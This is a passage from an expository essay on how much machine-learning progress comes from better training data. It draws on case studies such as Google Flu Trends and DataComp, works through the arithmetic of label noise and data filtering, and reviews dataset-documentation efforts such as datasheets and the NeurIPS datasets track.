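Data errors have also affected papers in prominent journals. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone found the data leakage. The paper reported that traces of microbes in tumours could reveal the type of cancer. Abraham Gihawi and colleagues showed in 2023 that many of the supposed microbial sequences were human, and that a step meant to make samples from different laboratories comparable had given each cancer type its own artificial signature. A model could then identify the cancer from the signature even when the sample contained no trace of a given microbe. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024.

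### COVID-19 scans

Early in the pandemic, hundreds of research groups built models to detect COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed this work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. They found 2,212 papers and preprints from January to October 2020, kept 415 after an initial screening, and examined in detail the 62 that passed basic quality checks. None of the 62 models was fit for clinical use.

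Poor data was behind many of the failures. Several groups took their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from a public collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A model can separate those two sets of images by telling adults from children, without learning anything about the disease. Other groups used "Frankenstein datasets", the review's term for datasets stitched together from several public collections and released under a new name. A team that combined two of these could have the same patient's image in both the training set and the test set.

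Better data alone would not have fixed these models. Many papers did not describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and few groups tested their models on patients from another hospital. The teams were also working in an emergency, when good images were scarce. A group that used children's X-rays may have known they were a poor comparison but had nothing better.

The clearest harm was that hundreds of teams wasted months on models that doctors could not use, at a time when a reliable one might have helped. Nobody knows how many of those teams would have succeeded with better data. The review does not show that the models injured patients, because most of them were never used in patient care.

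### Harm to patients in a working system

The best-measured case of harm from data in a working system involves a commercial program that American hospitals and insurers used to choose which patients with complex health needs should get extra help, such as additional nurses and appointments. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with patients' medical records in a 2019 paper in *Science*.

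Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients at the score that automatically put patients forward for the extra help. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care, so the program rated them as healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap in illness at the same score would raise the Black share of patients chosen for the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

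The fault was in the choice of label, which recorded spending when the hospitals wanted to know about illness. Careful cleaning would not have found this, because the cost records were sound and the program predicted costs well. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead. This reduced the bias by 84%, which is unusually strong evidence that the data caused it.

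Few studies can show how much harm poor data has done, because researchers need access to a program's scores, patients' outcomes and a better measure of what the program was meant to predict. Kopanitsa's study of four healthcare systems, for example, linked declining performance to missing inputs but could not show that the missing inputs caused the decline.

### How many AI projects fail because of data?

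Only weak evidence supports the common claims that 80% or more of AI projects fail and that data is the main reason. In 2018 the consultancy Gartner predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, in algorithms or in the teams managing them. Others have since repeated this forecast as a finding that 85% of AI projects fail because of poor data, but Gartner gave three causes, and a project can produce some wrong results without failing.

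In 2025 Gartner forecast that, by the end of 2026, organisations would abandon 60% of AI projects that lacked suitable data. The forecast covers only projects that already had a data problem. Gartner also has a financial interest in the forecast, because it sells advice on managing data.

A 2024 RAND study gives a better account of causes. James Ryseff and colleagues interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. The interviewees most often blamed leadership, such as managers who misunderstood the problem or changed priorities before a team could finish. Problems with data came second. The researchers also cite outside estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail, but their interviews can't confirm that rate because they didn't follow a set of projects from start to finish. They also didn't interview the managers whom the technical staff blamed, which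 may have affected how the causes ranked.

In *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture of causes in projects meant to help poor or neglected communities. They interviewed 26 researchers in 2025 and added their own experience, covering 38 projects in all. Data was a serious obstacle in some of them. One team spent months working with an organisation before learning that it had never collected the data they needed. Another took a year to get access to records, and had to place a student at the partner organisation as an intern to do so.

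Many of the other obstacles had nothing to do with data. Researchers needed publications more than working software, grants ran out, and the volunteers trained to use a system left. In one conservation project, a senior official loved the idea of using AI against poachers, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and guns.

Majumdar and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that 72% of such projects never leave research and development, but they list 23 of the 38 projects they studied (61%) as deployed. The difference probably arises because they started their search for interviewees with researchers who had published papers about their projects. Failure rates can vary widely with the choice of projects and the definition of success. For example, MIT's NANDA project reported in 2025 that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It measured success by financial results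 and mainly blamed tools that did not learn from feedback or fit into people's work.

Even a perfect record of failed projects would not show how many failed because of data, because the answer depends on how failures are counted. Suppose a project needs four things (good data, money, a suitable problem and a committed partner) and has an independent 70% chance of getting each one. All four come together in 0.7⁴, or 24%, of projects, so 76% fail. Good data is missing in 30% of all projects, which is 39% of the failures. But it is the only thing missing in 0.3 × 0.7³, or about 10%, of projects, so better data alone would have saved 14% of the failures. Either percentage could be reported as the share of failures "due to data", and surveys rarely state which they mean.

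### Google Flu Trends

Flawed modelling contributed at least as much as bad data to the famous failure of Google Flu Trends, though people often blame the data. The service, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate how many Americans had flu-like illness. Searches are available at once, while the reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects from doctors take a week or two to appear. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with past CDC figures and used the 45 that matched best.

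Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came outside the usual season. Google revised the model, but in the winter of 2012 to 2013 its estimates reached about twice the CDC's figures. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that the service had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

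There is a good case for blaming the data. People search for flu when they are ill, but also when news reports worry them. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest related terms and possible diagnoses, which probably led more people to search for flu treatments. The relationship between searches and illness had therefore changed since the engineers chose their terms, and collecting more searches of the same kind would not have helped.

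One argument for blaming the model is that the engineers chose its search terms from 50 million candidates with only 1,152 data points to match them against, so some terms were bound to fit by chance. Many people search for high school basketball in winter, for example, and the engineers had to remove such terms by hand. They also left out the CDC's figures from a couple of weeks earlier. Flu levels change slowly enough that these figures alone gave better estimates than Google's service did.

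Lazer and colleagues tested this by comparing the average error of three methods, measured in percentage points of doctor visits:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures alone | 0.311 |
| Google Flu Trends combined with older CDC figures | 0.232 |

The combination was best, so the searches did contain useful information. Adding a second source of data and a simple statistical correction removed more than half of the error. In 2015 Shihao Yang and colleagues went further with a model that combined search data with recent CDC figures and recalculated the weight of each search term every week, so that the weights changed as people's searches did. This model also beat Google's service.

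Whether this counts as fixing the data or fixing the model is partly a matter of definition. The CDC figures were new data for the system, but using them was a modelling decision, and the weekly updates were maintenance. The engineers could have noticed the problem much earlier by comparing their estimates with the CDC's reports, which made the true figures public within weeks.

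## When does improving the data pay more than improving the model?

Google Flu Trends had weaknesses in both its data and its model, so we can't tell from its history which deserved more work. An experiment that changes only one of them can help answer that question. Some contests do this by reversing the ordinary benchmark format. The organisers fix the model, the training procedure and usually the computing budget, and teams compete by changing the data. Any difference in the final score then comes from the data, apart from chance variation between training runs.

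Andrew Ng, who runs Landing AI, popularised the term "data-centric AI" for this way of improving a system. In a 2021 talk, he described a program that spotted defects in sheet steel with 76.2% accuracy. Engineers who worked on the model did not improve its accuracy, but those who worked on the data raised it to 93.1%. In Ng's two other examples, better data added about 3 and 0.4 percentage points. Ng chose all three examples, and his company sells software for improving image datasets.

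In his letter *Data-Centric AI Development* (2021), Ng complained that benchmarks had driven progress in model design but not in building datasets. The competition that followed gave entrants about 3,000 pictures of handwritten Roman numerals, some of them mislabelled or illegible. Entrants could correct, delete or add pictures, up to a limit of 10,000, and the organisers trained the same network on every entry. The best entries raised accuracy by more than 20 points, a large gain, though from a poor starting point and on a small problem.

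*The Road to Software 2.0 or Data-Centric AI*, from Stanford's Hazy Research group, makes a similar claim about image benchmarks. It credits augmentation with roughly ten points of accuracy after 2017, and model improvements with a few tenths of a point. Augmentation means training on altered copies of existing pictures, such as cropped or recoloured ones. An engineer can write the code for it without looking at the pictures, so those ten points did not come from careful labelling.

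### DataComp: choosing among 12.8 billion pictures

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) applied the design to datasets as large as those companies use. The fixed model was CLIP, a type of network from OpenAI that learns to match pictures with captions and can then sort photographs into categories without labelled examples of those categories.

They found about 88 billion captioned pictures in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They tried to download 40 billion and got 16.8 billion. They removed unsafe material, which was about 19% of the total, and near-copies of pictures in the test sets. They then drew 12.8 billion pairs at random from the rest to form the pool. Entrants pick a subset of the pool, and at the largest scale every model trains on 12.8 billion pairs, counting repeats, so each pair in a small subset is used several times.

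| Filter | Pairs kept | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average score on 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 0.621 |
| English captions that match the picture | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 0.636 |
| The 30% of pairs that match best | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 0.650 |
| The same 30%, if the picture also resembles one in ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 0.663 |

Discarding 89% of the pool raised accuracy on ImageNet by 6.9 points. With the same procedure and computing power, OpenAI's training data gave 75.5%. A larger model trained on another public dataset reached 78.5%, but needed nine times the computation. Random deletion never helped, so the gain came from which pairs were kept rather than from having fewer of them.

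The ImageNet figure overstates the benefit of the best filter, because that filter selects images similar to ImageNet's. Across all 38 tests, the gain was about four points. Gadre and colleagues also used OpenAI's trained CLIP models to score how well each caption matched its image, and the ninefold saving in compute excludes the compute used to train those models.

### DataComp-LM: keeping 1.6% of the web

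In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) assembled a text pool of 200 billion web documents containing 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested each filtering step by training models on the resulting data. Their main score is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

The team first extracts the text from each page's HTML. Many earlier datasets used text that Common Crawl had already extracted, and switching to a better extraction program added at least 2.5 points. Next, simple rules remove spam, pages in other languages and pages with repetitive text, and another program removes near-duplicates. Finally, a small classifier scores each remaining document, and the team keeps the top 10%. That leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool.

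The classifier learns from examples of good and ordinary text, and the choice of good examples mattered a great deal. The trained language model scored 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were answers to instructions plus popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. People's judgements of document quality were a poor guide to which text would help. Adding Wikipedia, books and scientific papers improved weaker datasets, but with this one it lowered a smaller model's score from 31.1 to 29.9. Most of the tests consist of questions, so text that explains things to a questioner probably suits them better than an encyclopedia does. Data quality here means fitness for a particular use, and the same filter might be a bad one for a model meant to write code.

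Li and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion parameters that scored 63.7% on MMLU. Meta's slightly larger Llama 3 8B scored 66.2%, and the two models had similar averages across 53 tasks, but training Meta's model took 6.6 times as much computation. This comparison is less controlled than the contest, because the models differ in more than their data and the team had added code and mathematics to its training data. When models were trained with the same recipe on 280 billion tokens, the one trained on the team's dataset scored 48.9 on the main measure, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, another carefully filtered collection, scored 41.9.

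### Gains since 2024

Later teams have kept finding ways to reduce training through better data. *FLUX* (2026) describes a filtering method that let a 3-billion-parameter model match DataComp-LM's score with 34% less computation. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model learned as much from 23 billion tokens of partly synthetic text as from 180 billion tokens of RedPajama. The paper comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, and RedPajama is an older dataset that is easy to beat. The reduction was 2.7-fold when compared with the best rival synthetic data.

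Data curation also improves models that answer questions about pictures. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compared pairs of models that differed only in the curation of their training data. At equal answer length, the model trained on curated data was right 17.6 percentage points more often. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) used the same kind of control, and also reports up to 150 times less training computation than some rival models. The comparison with rivals is much weaker evidence than the controlled result, because the rivals differ in design and had extensive further training.

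In the later stages of training, a small, well-chosen dataset can work almost as well as a much larger one. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 problems with worked solutions, mostly in mathematics, and picked 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. They trained copies of one model on different selections and tested them on a 30-question mathematics exam. The copy trained on the chosen 1,000 solved 15 questions, and one trained on a random 1,000 solved 11. Training on all 59,000 raised the score to 16 but took more than 50 times as much computation. The four-question gap between the chosen and random sets could partly be luck, because the exam was short. The model had also learned most of its mathematics already, so the examples mainly taught it to reason at length. A thousand examples would not teach a model a subject missing from its earlier training.

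### What a wrong label costs

Labels are easier to reason about than web pages, because there is a theory of how much a wrong one costs. Take a dataset with two possible labels, such as "disease" and "no disease", in which a share ρ has flipped at random. A training program has to tell a better rule from a worse one by comparing how often each agrees with the labels. The flips shrink the difference between the two rules to 1 − 2ρ of its true size, just as they shrink the gap between two models' test scores. Chance variation falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the smaller difference takes more of them:

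examples needed with noise = examples needed without noise / (1 − 2ρ)²

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved a guarantee of this form in 1988. At ρ = 10%, the divisor is 0.8², or 0.64, so 1,000 noisy labels are worth about 640 clean ones.

By the same formula, perfectly relabelling those 1,000 examples would add the equivalent of 360 clean labels. It would take 563 new examples with the same error rate to add as much, because each is worth 0.64 clean labels.

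| Labels flipped | Clean labels that 1,000 noisy ones are worth | New noisy examples that equal relabelling all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 810 | 235 |
| 10% | 640 | 563 |
| 20% | 360 | 1,778 |
| 30% | 160 | 5,250 |
| 40% | 40 | 24,000 |

At a 10% error rate, relabelling everything is better value than collecting more data only if rechecking an example costs less than 56% of the price of a new one. At 20%, rechecking is worth up to 1.8 times that price. Rechecking is often cheaper for the eye-screening project, because a new photograph requires a patient, a camera and a field worker as well as a grader. Someone labelling pictures from the web gets each new picture almost free and may do better to collect more.

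Software that finds suspicious labels makes rechecking even more effective. Suppose it flags 160 of the 1,000 labels, and 80 of those are wrong, close to the rate of one in two that Northcutt and colleagues found. Correcting them cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, which makes the dataset equivalent to 922 clean labels. The same improvement would take 440 new examples, so rechecking one flagged label helps as much as adding almost three new examples.

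These calculations show how the need for data grows with noise. They come from a worst-case guarantee, so a real model may need less data. They also assume that the errors are random.

Collecting more data does not correct errors that follow a pattern. If 10% of patients have mild disease and the graders miss three in ten of those cases, the rate in the labels will be about 7%. With 1,000 photographs, chance could move that figure by 1.6 points either way. With 100,000, the margin shrinks to 0.16 points, but the estimate is still about three points too low. A model trained on those labels learns which mild cases graders overlook, and it learns this better with more examples. To correct the errors, someone has to find out what the graders are missing.

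### When cleaning changes little

Cleaning often has no measurable effect. The best-known test is CleanML, which Peng Li and colleagues published in 2021. CleanML compared seven kinds of model trained with and without cleaning on 14 real datasets, mostly tables of records. It repeated each comparison over many random splits of the data and applied a statistical correction, because with so many comparisons some would look significant by chance.

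The results depended on the type of error. Correcting wrong labels usually helped, and filling in missing values often beat deleting the incomplete records. Removing outliers (unusually high or low values) mostly made no difference, but it could help or hurt. Fixing inconsistent spellings rarely mattered. Removing duplicates mostly had no effect or made things worse, perhaps because the programs that look for duplicates also delete similar but genuine records.

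CleanML tested automatic methods, so it does not show what a curator who understood the records would have achieved. The researchers also added some of the wrong labels themselves, and such errors may be easier to correct than real ones. But automatic cleaning is what most teams can afford, and the study gives them good reason to measure its effect before paying for more cleaning.

Networks can also learn from data whose labels are mostly wrong. In 2017 David Rolnick and colleagues took pictures of handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled pictures for every correctly labelled one. A network trained on this mixture still got more than 90% of test digits right. The random labels are spread over ten digits, so of every 101 pictures of a seven, about 11 are labelled "seven" and about 10 carry each of the other labels. The correct label is still the most common one, and with enough pictures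 the network can learn it.

With only two labels, a network can tolerate much less label noise, since the labels carry no information once 50% are flipped. The researchers also added pictures with noisy labels to the clean ones instead of replacing them, so the network had as many good examples as before. A network trained only on clean digits gets over 99% right. Going from fewer than 1 error in 100 to almost 10 might be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but not for reading cheques.

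### More computing power changes the best filter

A filter that helps a small training run can hurt a large one. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, trained CLIP models on a pool of 128 million image-text pairs, with and without a popular filter that keeps 10% of them. Training on the filtered data gave a score 7.5 points higher when the run covered 128 million pairs, counting repeats, but training on the unfiltered data gave the higher score once the run passed about 450 million.

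By then, the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair only three or four times. A model learns less from an example each time it is repeated, which Goyal and colleagues model as exponential decay. In a simplified version, suppose a good example is worth 3 units the first time, each repeat is worth 80% of the one before, and a fresh poor example is worth 1 unit. The fifth repeat is worth 3 × 0.8⁵ = 0.98 units, so from that point a fresh poor example is more useful than repeating the good one.

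This does not contradict DataComp-LM, where the ranking of datasets in small models closely matched the ranking in larger ones. DataComp-LM did not test what happens when good data runs out, because it gave bigger models bigger pools. For the smallest model, the filtered text was 1.6% of the pool, or about 7 billion tokens, and training used 8 billion. For a model 17 times as large, the figures were about 125 billion and 138 billion. Training therefore made roughly one pass through the filtered text at both sizes.

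Researchers disagree about whether the best filter becomes predictably less strict as training computation increases. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web pages by their similarity to practice questions from benchmarks. Training on the pages it selected took 4.7 times less computation than training on unfiltered text to reach the same score. The best share of text to keep rose from 3% for a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to 30% for one of 10²³. The 30% figure is an extrapolation, because most of the 500 models behind it used less than a tenth of the larger run's computation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) looked for the same trend with a different filter and found no clear one after accounting for random variation between runs.

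The ranking method also had a drawback. Models trained on text chosen for ten standard tests did best on those tests but ranked third on 39 others, behind models trained on more broadly chosen text. Some apparent improvements in data quality therefore reflect a closer match to the tests used to measure them.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) claim in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that with enough computing power "the best data filter is no data filter". They took a random sample of Common Crawl containing 670 million tokens, filtered it in five ways, and trained models of several sizes for increasing lengths of time. Models with 15 million parameters kept doing better on most of the filtered versions, but those with 330 million or more eventually did best on the raw text.

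They then deliberately added junk to the training data. One kind was strings of random letters. Large models learned to tell these from real text, and their performance dropped only slightly. Another kind was real web pages with the words in random order, and large models did better with these pages than without them. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris" close together.

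Mohri and colleagues estimate that the whole 240-trillion-token pool would start to beat one common filtered version at about 10³⁰ training operations, some 2,000 times the largest run they cite. The estimate may be far too high or far too low, because it extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger.

They also limit the claim to noise that a large model can recognise and ignore. It cannot recognise a fluent false statement, so enough pages giving Copenhagen as the capital of France would teach it that. They think the web has few such pages. In a quick check of four exam subjects, documents that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. A hospital's records can easily contain too many errors that the model cannot recognise, since a missed case looks exactly like a healthy patient.

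Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, propose a way to predict which gains from data curation will last. If the raw training data already match the task, curation only helps the model reach the same performance sooner, and a bigger budget erases the advantage. If the data and the task differ, the gain persists. They measure the mismatch by training a model on the uncurated data and comparing its errors on that data with its errors on the task. A team can do this before curating the data.

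### "The Bitter Lesson"

The title of the no-filter paper refers to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power are the most effective in the long run. Researchers kept building their own knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision. This helped at first and pleased the researchers, but it later held back progress, and programs that relied on search and learning did better. Sutton called the lesson bitter because people don't like to learn that building in their expertise didn't help in the long run.

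A filter encodes human knowledge about what good text looks like, so Sutton's lesson seems to apply. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a study of released models, supports him. It attributes progress among the strongest models mainly to training computation, which grew almost 5,000-fold. Technical improvements had their largest effects on smaller, cheaper models.

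But Sutton's argument is against building in human knowledge, and much of the best curation no longer relies on it. DataComp-LM's winning filter was a trained classifier, and human judgements of quality were little help. The method that matched text to benchmarks automated even more of the choice. If computers learn which data to keep, curation is one of the general methods Sutton recommended. The essay also barely addresses problems where more computing power cannot supply the missing data, such as photographs of eyes that nobody took.

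### How much recent progress came from data?

The most direct estimate comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han. They collected a typical published model recipe and a typical public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using the combinations. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of improvement were largely independent, so either could be made first.

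The advantage of better data may be smaller at the scale companies use. Their largest run used 10¹⁹ operations, tens of millions of times fewer than a leading company's. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, and that many model improvements exist to keep very large training runs from breaking down. Such an improvement doesn't help in a small experiment but may be indispensable in a big one. The scores also come from ten fairly easy tests, and different tests would favour different data.

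*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of language network, to Transformers. The switch gave a modest advantage in small models and a greater one in larger models. But the study did not vary the data, so it doesn't show how better data would have compared, and it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

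*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues from experience that better data matters far more than most of the changes people call algorithmic. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds this plausible. Its author's best guess is that the computation needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, which would mean a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart. The two models' designs are too similar to explain a gain that large. Better data could explain much of it, and so could a few designs that work better at scale, but the author doubts that either explanation fully accounts for the estimate. There is good evidence that data contributed more for small and medium-sized models, but nobody outside the companies has tested this for the largest ones.

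### What would the data cost?

Data looks cheap partly because developers don't pay the people who wrote most of it. In a 2025 paper, Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel argued that training data should be the most expensive part of a large language model. They estimated that paying people to produce the data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

A rough calculation shows where such numbers come from. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. If writers were paid $4 an hour and produced 1,000 words an hour, that much text would cost about $45 billion. Training took about 31 million processor-hours, which at $2 an hour is about $60 million, so the text would cost around 700 times as much as the training.

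This is a reasonable measure of how much labour the models depend on, but not of what each page is worth to a developer. People wrote most of the text for other reasons, and the same page can train any number of models. DataComp-LM's filters also discard more than 98% of the web, so a developer who had to pay for text would never commission most of it. But payment would make selection more valuable, because a company that pays for every page has a reason to work out which ones it needs.

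### The case for using less

Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* that researchers should already be choosing smaller datasets to save energy. They cite methods that remove 25% of ImageNet's training images with no loss of accuracy. They measured that training with a quarter fewer images used 24 to 33% less energy, depending on the network.

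Choosing which pictures to keep can take as much computation as a full training run. In that case, the smaller dataset saves enough computation to make up for the selection after three or four uses. A team that trains one model once would waste energy by pruning the dataset, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that researchers trained models on ImageNet from scratch at least 46,000 times between 2017 and 2025. If its makers had released a smaller version, it would have saved at least 1.4 gigawatt-hours.

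They acknowledge that pruning can remove rare cases. Losing a few hundred pictures of an unusual lesion would barely change average accuracy, but it would harm the patients who have that lesion. Training that uses less energy may also lead researchers to run more experiments, which would use up the energy saved. The case for pruning is strongest for a shared dataset of common objects and weakest for medicine or driving, where rare examples matter most.

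### How a team can decide

A team can use a few training runs to find out which investment it needs. Suppose the eye-screening developers train the same network on a quarter, a half and all of their photographs, and its error rate falls from 12% to 9% to 6.8%. Each doubling removes about a quarter of the errors, so another doubling should bring the rate to about 5%, and more photographs are worth buying. If the three rates are instead 7.1%, 7.0% and 7.0%, more photographs of the same kind will barely reduce the error rate.

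Specialists should next re-examine 100 of the model's apparent mistakes on clinic photographs. If 60 involve dusty photographs or wrong labels, the team should spend its money on collecting dusty photographs and on regrading. If most involve clear photographs with correct labels, the team has a reason to try a larger network or sharper input images.

Most organisations will gain more from improving their data. They can download a strong model, but not data specific to their work, such as photographs from their own clinics. Their errors also tend to be systematic, so neither a bigger model nor a bigger dataset will remove them. A company training a very large model on web text is in nearly the opposite position. Most of the noise in its data is easy to recognise, it may run out of good text before it runs out of computing power, and each year it can be less strict about what it keeps. It still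 has to be careful when buying a task for later training, where a few hundred examples can change how the model behaves.

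## What has been done to raise the standing of data work, and has it worked?

Reformers have introduced standard forms for describing datasets, a conference track for dataset papers, European legal rules, and software that checks data automatically. The conference track clearly changed what researchers submit, but they fill in the forms mostly when a website or conference requires them. Nobody has shown that data work now counts for more when universities and companies hire or promote people.

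### Datasheets and dataset cards

An electronic component comes with a datasheet listing, for example, the voltages it can safely take. In 2021 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should have one. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it should cover why the makers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what people should and should not use it for, and who distributes and maintains it. The makers fill it in by answering questions, which according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) include who funded the dataset, whether it identifies groups by gender or race, and whether personal data came from the people themselves or from somebody else. Gebru and colleagues hoped that users would choose data more carefully and that makers would think harder about their decisions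 if they had to write them down.

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) turned these questions into a yes-or-no checklist and applied it to 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UCI repository. Very few had more than half of the information the checklist covers.

| Information on the dataset's download page | Share of datasets |
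|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used it for | 95% |
| Number of examples | 90% |
| Licence or terms of use | 79% |
| How the makers sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 39% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
| Who collected it and what they were paid | 8% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| A list of known errors | 0% |

Users could learn what a dataset was good for, but much less about the work of making it. Documentation also varied greatly between websites. All 25 datasets on OpenML and all 25 on UCI had a licence, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. Every Hugging Face page had information about updates, but no OpenML or UCI page did. Rondina and colleagues attribute such gaps to whether a site has a field for the information. If they are right, a website can easily get people to document more by adding a field.

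Hugging Face provides a template for documenting datasets, called a dataset card. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* found that the cards for 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads. That analysis detected section titles, so a section with little content could still count. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined the content of 321 cards and found that 43% gave information on who annotated the data and 18% on who produced the source material.

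Datasets look better documented in their papers than on their download pages. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for 30 standard items of documentation in 602 papers, mostly about heavily downloaded datasets, and people checked its answers for 102 of the papers. The average paper contained 19.2 of the items, or 64%. More than 90% discussed the dataset's uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave the data's collection dates. So the limitations are often written down, but someone who downloads a dataset without reading its paper may never see them.

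Authors also seem to respond to what a publisher expects. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared papers in general data journals with 232 dataset papers from the NeurIPS conference, which encourages authors to follow documentation frameworks. About 65% of the NeurIPS papers discussed how far the data would generalise, against 8% of the journal papers. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the encouragement, because many scientists who write for data journals aren't thinking about machine learning.

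Documentation can be complete and still not be useful. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that conference checklists and datasheets lack measurable standards of quality, so a team can satisfy them by truthfully describing a careless labelling process. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) audited the documentation of 16 resources for evaluating models. All mentioned the intended users or setting, but none gave a workable way to connect a model's score to those users.

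It can also be hard to agree on whether an answer is right. Arda and colleagues measured agreement between their checkers with a statistic similar to kappa. Agreement was 0.96 for whether a dataset was continuously updated, but only about 0.45 for descriptions of how the makers had cleaned the data or analysed the annotations. Conferences can easily require those descriptions but will find them much harder to check.

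### The NeurIPS track

NeurIPS opened a Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021. Vanschoren and Yeung wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* that most of the conference's researchers focused on designing algorithms and often had trouble finding good datasets to test them on, so many used whatever was convenient. A year later NeurIPS described data work as "often still undervalued" and said that ordinary reviewing suited it badly. Reviewers of a dataset often can't avoid knowing who made it, and they need to check whether the makers collected it responsibly and will keep it available.

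The organisers received 484 papers in the first year and accepted 174, or 36%, according to Vanschoren and Yeung's *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*. The 2021 papers had their own proceedings, but NeurIPS has published the track's papers in its main proceedings since 2022, according to its *Datasets and Benchmarks* page. A dataset paper therefore looks much like a paper about a new algorithm on a researcher's CV.

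According to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), submissions to the Datasets and Benchmarks track rose to 987 in 2023 and 1,820 in 2024, when the acceptance rate was 25.3%, close to the main track's. In 2025 they reached 1,995, about four times the 2021 figure. Submissions to the main conference more than doubled over the same years, so growth in the field explains only part of the increase.

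Although the track has grown, it may have raised the standing of people who build benchmarks more than that of people who clean and maintain data. In its report on the 2025 track, NeurIPS says that 84% of accepted papers introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation. Researchers who build a test set can rank 20 models on it and present the scores, which gives reviewers something familiar to judge. A team that spends two years correcting an existing training set has fewer results to show.

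### Croissant, and reviewers who did not look at the data

In 2025 the track began requiring authors to put their datasets in a lasting public repository and to describe them in Croissant, a standard format that software can read. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) lists the four parts of a Croissant file: general facts such as the name and licence, a list of the files, the structure of the records, and details needed for machine learning, such as which examples are for training and which for testing. A program can use this information to load a dataset without custom code and to detect missing files or renamed columns.

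Writing a Croissant file by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes. Hugging Face and similar sites generate one automatically, but only after the owner uploads the data, which a hospital usually can't do with patient records. Al Attrach and colleagues built a tool that runs on the owner's computer, and it described a large intensive care database in about half a minute. But software can only recover what is in the files, so it can detect that a column contains whole numbers from 0 to 4 but not why the graders disagreed about them.

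After the 2025 round, NeurIPS surveyed authors and reviewers. Of the 851 authors who replied, 58% said the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, and 25% said the quality of reviewing still needed to improve. Some in the second group complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about real-world impact, an attitude the track was meant to change.

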